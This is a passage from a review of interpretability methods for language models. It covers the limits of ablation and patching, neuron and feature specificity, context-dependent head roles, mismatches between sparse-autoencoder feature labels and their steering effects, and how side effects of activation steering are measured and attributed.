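Replacement can also miss damage that zeroing would reveal. A neuron that helps the model read any question may have the same activation on both versions of a prompt, so replacing one value with the other changes nothing. A low loss across domains could therefore mean only that the neurons do not encode the difference between the two answers. The zeroing results are evidence against this explanation, because the loss across domains stayed between 0.3 and 1.3 points.

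Different scoring methods may explain why Onami and colleagues had to discard shared neurons while Han and colleagues did not. Han and colleagues scored a neuron by how much its activation differed between opposite prompts, which tends to exclude neurons that are necessary for every question. Onami and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by its gradient on a single prompt, so a neuron that contributes to every answer could score highly on every task.

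### A specific set need not contain a specific neuron

All three studies removed neurons in sets. Even if a set matters much more for one task than for others, the same may not be true of any single neuron in it.

Suppose ten neurons each contribute 10 points of accuracy to arithmetic. Each also contributes 10 points to one other task, such as translation or spelling, and that task is different for every neuron. If the contributions add up, removing all ten neurons lowers accuracy by 100 points on arithmetic and by only 10 on each of the other tasks. The set is specific to arithmetic, even though every neuron in it matters just as much for another task. By the measure that Spence and colleagues used to rank genes, each neuron has a specificity of 0.5 for arithmetic, and the set has a specificity of 0.91.

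A set of components can be specific to a behaviour even when its individual members are not, because their other roles do not overlap. The three "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found suggest that this is a plausible way for a network with superposition to work.

Single neurons are also hard to test because their contributions overlap. When Onami and colleagues removed neurons in order of their scores, accuracy barely changed over the first 100 and fell clearly only between about 100 and 1,000. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a more extreme case in neurons that support language processing in general. Masking any one had little effect, and performance stayed close to normal as the researchers masked more, then suddenly collapsed.

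The same can happen in a very small set of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that tend to matter on the same prompts. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". The model completes "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without the group it gives "crucial" a higher probability.

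The researchers measured how far an ablation shifted the model's predictions for the next word, where 0 means no change. Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons produced a median shift of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually produced a shift near zero. The researchers then kept the six neurons, along with four others that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, and removed the rest of the neurons in those six layers. The median shift was only 0.053. The group is therefore necessary and, within those layers, nearly sufficient.

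But removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues compare the group to redundant voters, whose decision changes only when several are missing. Removing just one neuron would have suggested that it had nothing to do with "an", and removing all six would not reveal whether each one has other uses. To support a claim about a single neuron, researchers would need to remove it alone and together with different members of the group, and measure other behaviours each time.

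Part of a network's activity can also be specific to a task even when no single neuron is. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined networks trained on several tasks, including some whose individual units showed no division of labour. It divided the activations into subspaces, which are sets of directions, and found that some subspaces selectively supported one task and some another.

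### A specific effect need not reveal a function

A single component can pass the cross-task test and still have a function unrelated to the task. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this by using neuroscience methods to study a simulation of an early Atari games console's processor, whose workings engineers already understood. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's behaviours.

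"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each of a chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games still started and drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and for 186 others it stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest stopped none.

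Those 186 transistors count as specific under the cross-task test because each is essential for one game and unnecessary for the other two. The simulation is deterministic, so they are not false positives caused by noise. But no transistor in the chip is dedicated to *Donkey Kong*, because transistors form simple circuits, such as those that add two binary digits, that any program may use. If only one of the three games needs a certain instruction before it draws its first picture, a transistor that supports this instruction will appear specific to that game. Testing a fourth game that uses the same instruction would reveal the mistake.

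A "legal neuron" could be specific in the same way. It might help a model compare long passages or handle exceptions to rules, and legal questions might be the only ones among the seven tasks that require this. Onami and colleagues found that the neurons for the three legal tests overlapped more than most, even though the tests covered Chinese, American and Swiss law. The overlap could reflect a shared legal function or a more general one that legal questions need. In several models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical reasoning, which favours the more general function.

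Two tasks can show a double dissociation even if neither has its own module. In a double dissociation, removing one set of components impairs only the first task, and removing another set impairs only the second. Neuropsychologists often treat this pattern as evidence of two separate processes. The chip would show the same pattern if removing one transistor stopped only *Donkey Kong* and removing another stopped only *Space Invaders*, although it has no module for either game.

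*How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) makes a related point about recordings of brain activity. Suppose two tasks use the same process, but one requires more of it. If one brain region is most active at moderate demand and another at high demand, the two regions will seem selective for different tasks. Difficulty is less likely to explain the results for the four domains that Han and colleagues compared, because average accuracy was similar in all four (81% to 85%).

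Jonas and Kording suggested that their experiment would have been more informative if the chip could have repeated a single operation, such as addition, instead of running a whole game. This is easier with language models because researchers can choose prompts that differ in one respect. Researchers can also start from the components and look for the behaviour. Shilov and colleagues tested their groups on a further ten million prompts, without deciding in advance what each group was for. The full group for "an" was necessary and sufficient on 20,339 of them, and 99.7% of these ended in the word "an". A description that holds across so many unselected prompts is much less likely to be an accident of the chosen tasks than one based on three games or seven benchmarks.

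## Does the effect persist across contexts, and what else changes?

The cross-task experiments measured the average loss of accuracy on named tasks over fixed sets of prompts. An average can hide how much a component's effect varies between prompts, and accuracy on a named task doesn't measure what else changed in the model's behaviour. Both limitations matter to anyone who wants to use an attribution to predict or control what a model does on new text.

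A component's effect in one context may not appear in another because later layers combine its output with other information. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), where a comes from the component under study and b comes from elsewhere. When b is 1, raising a from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. When b is 0, the same change does nothing. Two teams could therefore both measure the effect correctly and disagree about whether it exists, if one used only prompts where b = 1 and the other only prompts where b = 0. The effects of some aggression genes in flies may depend on other genes in the same way.

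### The same heads with a different question

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) kept the facts in the prompt fixed and changed only the question. Each prompt stated whether each of the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C was present in a diagram. The question was either whether there was a path from A through B to C or whether an arrow led straight from A to C.

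They nudged the output of an attention head and measured how strongly later components responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the first question to the second more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.011 to 0.024 units per unit of nudge. It also moved the first head's influence on another head close to zero, from −0.0145 to 0.001. The pattern of influence shifted in all five models they tested.

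They also report that influence changed more between questions than importance did, where importance is how much mean ablation reduces the correct answer's lead. This comparison is weak because a single late component accounted for at least 97.8% of the squared importance in each model, so the pattern of importance could change little. Among the three heads alone, influence changed less than importance in two of the four models.

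A second experiment is more informative about what a head does. Each prompt contained numbered facts and a question about fact 1 or fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett left the written question unchanged and edited the activations at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, adding or subtracting the average difference between the activations for the two questions. Both models then gave the answer to the other question on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random edits changed none of the answers.

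The edit also changed which fact later heads responded to. When the written question was about fact 1, fact 2's share of two heads' responses rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen. A researcher who had studied only the first question could easily have labelled either head "reads fact 1", but "carries whichever fact the model is retrieving" would describe both conditions. Restoring either head alone to its earlier output, however, undid only 0.6% to 1.6% of the change in the answer.

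Knowing the context helped predict a head's effects much more in Gemma than in Qwen. For each prompt, the researchers estimated how one head responds to an earlier one, once with the edit and once without. Using the estimate for the model's current state, instead of the average of the two, reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. The estimates came from the same prompts as the predictions, so it is unclear how well they would work on new prompts.

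Context can also change the size of an effect, rather than switching it on or off as in the ReLU example. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on diagram questions, then asked them whether two arrows were both present. They gave the earlier head the push it would normally receive from the first arrow. When the second arrow was present, so that the first could decide the answer, the later head's squared response was 1.4 times as large in Gemma and 1.5 times as large in Qwen as when the second arrow was absent.

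### What activates a feature and what it causes

Researchers label a feature using the texts that activate it most strongly. These texts show what activates the feature, but its effect depends on what later layers do with it. For example, a feature that is active on question marks might make "Yes" more likely as the next word, even if "Yes" appears in none of those texts.

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature at a single strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered at a range of strengths in both directions, and also with several features together. They labelled one feature in Gemma-2-2B after the text on which it was most active, which was disclaimers in which the model describes itself as an AI and compares itself with humans. They then collected 36 answers to three open-ended questions at each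 strength.

Subtracting the feature's direction reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. It also raised the share written in a collective voice, using "we" and "our", from 5.6% to 100%, which would be hard to predict from the label. The vocabulary was 98% as varied as in normal answers, so the model had not just broken down.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the collective voice as replacing the disclaimer, but every answer had the collective voice and 61.1% still had a disclaimer. The label therefore correctly described one of the feature's effects but omitted a larger one.

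The evidence from Qwen3-1.7B is less clear. Both subtracting and adding a feature with a similar label reduced disclaimers, from 87.5% of answers to 3.1% at the strongest subtraction and to zero at the strongest addition. A moderate addition made the answers sound contemplative, but only 12 of 96 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Much of that change could be the text breaking down rather than a second effect of the feature.

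It is not known how often labels and effects differ in this way. A screen of 50 Qwen features found no further case, but it had little chance of finding one because Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths needed to change its style. The labels also came from answers the team collected for the study, and top examples from a much larger body of text might have revealed the collective voice.

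### One feature, many output changes

A feature can have a correct label and a real effect but still push the output in different directions in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this in Gemma-2-2B by removing one feature at a time, in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recording how the score of every possible next word changed. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction from the activations, although the amount varies, so any difference in the direction of the output change must arise in later layers.

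They compared these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For example, the similarity is 1 if removing a feature lowers only the score of "apple" in both prompts, and 0 if it lowers only the score of "apple" in one prompt and only the score of "car" in the other.

Hoang and colleagues studied two kinds of feature. "Pointer-like" features were active on almost every prompt of a task, such as copying a word from earlier in the text or translating one. "Value-like" features helped store facts about which country a city is in. The team made 239 selections of pointer-like features across four tasks and three autoencoders, counting a feature again if it served more than one task. Only three had one steady direction of effect. Another three varied within a few directions, 74 were diffuse,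 and 159 fitted none of the patterns the team had defined.

The value-like features were more orderly, but of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had one steady direction. About 19% varied within a few directions, and more than half fit no pattern. The team selected the two kinds of feature by different methods and studied one layer of one model, so the contrast between them is less secure than the finding that steady directions are rare in both.

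The features can still be important despite these results. When the task was to find which label goes with certain words in the prompt, removing nine pointer-like features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

A feature can change the output in different ways across contexts and still have a single function. A feature that helps to copy words should make "apple" more likely when the word to copy is "apple" and "car" more likely when it is "car", so its effects on individual words would look inconsistent even if it did the same job every time. The attribution "helps the model copy" could therefore be correct even if "makes the model say *apple*" is not. The inconsistency is a bigger problem for steering, because adding a fixed direction may not produce the same change in every context.

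### What counts as a side effect

Steering can also change things other than the target. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, tested this with MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes chest X-ray reports. They steered with 67 features, chosen mainly because their labels accurately predicted when the features would activate, and compared the steered and unsteered reports for 7,906 X-ray studies.

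GPT-4o scored each pair of reports from 0 to 1 for on-target changes, which concerned the concept in the feature's label, and off-target changes, which altered any other information. It had to ignore differences in wording or order. The researchers counted a change as present if its score passed 0.1.

Steering caused more off-target than on-target changes. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports had on-target changes alone. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change. For three features, more than half of the reports had off-target changes and almost none had on-target ones. In one example, steering with a feature labelled as telephone notification of findings added two unrelated findings to the report, a collapsed lung and a second build-up of fluid.

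The definition makes off-target changes easier to find than on-target ones, because each feature has one target and a report contains many other statements. If a report had ten other statements and each had a 5% chance of changing, about 40% of reports would show an off-target change. Some off-target changes are also medically connected to the target. For example, a feature for fluid around the lungs also introduced partial lung collapse, which often accompanies it. And a report that already mentions the concept has little room for an on-target change. But Bouzid and colleagues say that most off-target changes did not come from medical connections, and an invented collapsed lung is a serious error whatever its cause.

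Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features would cause side effects before steering with them. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than 0.05. The "collateral" is this count divided by the size of the change in the output. If 30 later features change and the output changes by 10 units, the collateral is 3. Stability, measured separately, is the average cosine similarity between the output change in each context and the feature's average output change, ignoring the sign.

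The predictions used information available without steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its neighbours and which words it would directly promote. The rank correlations between the predicted and measured numbers of moved features ranged from 0.38 to 0.63. Duan then chose features with good and bad predictions and compared them on new texts.

| Model | Stability, good and bad predictions | Collateral, good and bad predictions |
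|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.43 and 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.21 and 0.28 |

The predictions helped with both measures only in GPT-2. The most useful single predictor in GPT-2 was whether other features had similar directions, since superposition should cause the most interference between such features. In Llama, it was the size of the feature's direct effect on word scores.

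Duan's collateral covers much more than off-target changes in a radiology report. If a feature for plural subjects makes a plural verb more likely by activating a later feature for plural verbs, the later feature counts as collateral even though it is part of the intended effect. So high collateral does not prove that the model's behaviour has changed in an unwanted way, although low collateral is evidence that an effect is contained.

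Other researchers measure behaviour directly. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) defines side effects as changes in any behaviour other than the target, and aims to predict how much steering will strengthen or weaken each one. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) averages the decline on eleven measures besides the target. Methods with adjustable strength generally had larger side effects as they became more effective, and no activation steering method offered a clearly better trade-off than instructing the model in the prompt.

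| Source | What counts as a side effect |
|---|---|
| Bouzid and colleagues | Any change in a report's information that does not concern the feature's label |
| Duan | Movement in later features, relative to the size of the change in the output |
| *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | Changes in behaviours other than the target |
| *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | Average decline on eleven other measures |

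### Is the intervention to blame?

Side effects seem to count against the claim that a feature is specific to the behaviour in its label. Defenders can reply that steering pushes activations outside their normal range, so later layers receive input unlike anything in training, and the resulting errors come from the intervention rather than the feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this as one possible explanation for poor results. Another is entanglement, where the steering direction overlaps with other features and changes them too.

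The premise of the reply is sound. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several standard interventions often produce activations unlike natural ones. They cite experiments that multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which a typical negative multiplier left 44.7% to 100% of activations with lengths outside the normal range, depending on the autoencoder.

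Pushing activations outside their normal range may be harmless, because the unusual part may not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call the change pernicious if it triggers computations that the model does not normally perform. These computations could cause the side effects, but they could also cause the intended effect. Defending an attribution by blaming side effects on them is therefore risky, because the same doubt applies to the steering result that supports the attribution.

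Liu and Chen (2026) tested that possibility in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed activations out of range. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to tell whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

Distance from normal activations was a poor warning sign of misleading interventions. Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how often it ranked a success through a hidden pathway as more abnormal than a genuine success, so 0.5 is chance. Two common measures scored between 0.20 and 0.62, and in many tests the misleading interventions were closer to normal than the genuine ones. Searching for an effective direction made the problem worse. On a task about "he" and "she", when a pathway could push individual neurons out of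 range, 81% to 100% of the successes from a trained search relied mainly on the planted pathways.

Such pathways seem to matter much less in untampered models, where at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions relied on later neurons leaving their normal range, even though some of the interventions were up to five times the usual size. But when the researchers barred the search from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on subject-verb agreement relied on later neurons leaving that range.

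The check behind the 0.8% figure caught 80% to 94% of misleading successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. The figure also covers only interventions that produced the intended answer. It makes one kind of artefact an unlikely explanation for most intended effects on these tasks, but does not show how often an artefact causes side effects.

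### Small doses, real activations and unrelated features

Researchers can test whether a side effect comes from the component by steering weakly and in both directions. Suppose adding a direction lowers translation accuracy by 5 points, and subtracting it raises accuracy by 1 point. Half the difference between the two results, 3 points, depends on the direction. The other 2 points are damage that occurs either way. If the network responds smoothly, halving the steering strength halves the first part to 1.5 points but cuts the second to about a quarter, or 0.5. Side effects that stay proportional to steering strength when steering is weak are therefore more likely to come from entanglement.

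*Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that some weak steering improved performance on measures unrelated to the target, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. General damage would not behave like this, so at least some side effects come from the direction itself. Duan repeated the GPT-2 comparison at half and double the usual dose. Features with good predictions kept their advantage in stability at all three doses, but their advantage in collateral weakened at the highest dose, possibly because strong steering adds damage that has little to do with the feature.

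Small doses may have effects too small to matter. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), steering by a quarter of a standard deviation typically changed the probability of an answer by less than 0.1%. But the direction of the effect usually held at larger doses. An attribution score had the same sign as the steering effect for 753 of 756 feature-task pairs at 2 standard deviations, and for 712 of them at 10.

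Activation patching uses values from a real input instead of an arbitrary amount. Han and colleagues patched between their opposite prompts, and zeroing and mean ablation gave the same division between domains, so abnormal values are unlikely to have produced that division. Patching changes everything that differs between the two inputs, so they should differ in only one respect.

Swapping only part of an activation can still create an unnatural one. In an example from Grant and colleagues, natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Steering in a straight line has a similar problem if natural activations lie on a curve. For example, the midpoint between opposite points on a ring is the ring's empty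 centre. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) avoids this by steering along the surface on which natural activations lie.

Researchers can also apply a similar but unrelated disturbance as a control, as Eftekharizadeh proposed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines how a model arrives at its stated confidence in an answer. Interventions at one position in the text changed that confidence. The same interventions at the next position moved the activations about as far from normal but had a markedly different effect, so how far the activations moved cannot by itself explain the result.

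Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made the comparison with features in Qwen. They subtracted three at once, whose labels concerned philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. None of these has an obvious connection with cooking, but some of the model's tomato soup recipes kept their layout and listed meaningless codes instead of ingredients. Across six prompts, 7 of 72 answers contained such codes. The researchers then subtracted five other sets of three features that were active on ordinary text and had the same combined length, and none of the 360 answers contained codes. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced codes in 6 of 2,400 answers.

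Pushing the unrelated features did, however, make between 8.3% and 54.2% of answers degenerate, for example by repeating a word, compared with 4.2% for the original three. So the codes were specific to the original features, while general breakdown was a common result of pushing the model that hard. The codes may still be an artefact of the size of the push, which was about 60% as long as a typical activation. A side effect can be specific to one direction and still never occur when the model runs normally.

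The radiology results probably mix the two kinds of side effect as well. Bouzid and colleagues tried steering strengths from 1 to 100 and chose 10 because it produced noticeable changes while seeming to keep the model within its normal range. Activations in that layer had an average length of about 22, so if the features' directions have length 1, the added vector was nearly half as long as a typical activation. Three features caused off-target changes in more than half of the reports and almost no on-target changes, which suggests how much a vector of that size can disrupt a report without producing the change the label describes. Steering the same reports with unrelated vectors of equal length would show how much disruption to expect from any vector of that size, and only disruption beyond that amount could be attributed to a particular feature.
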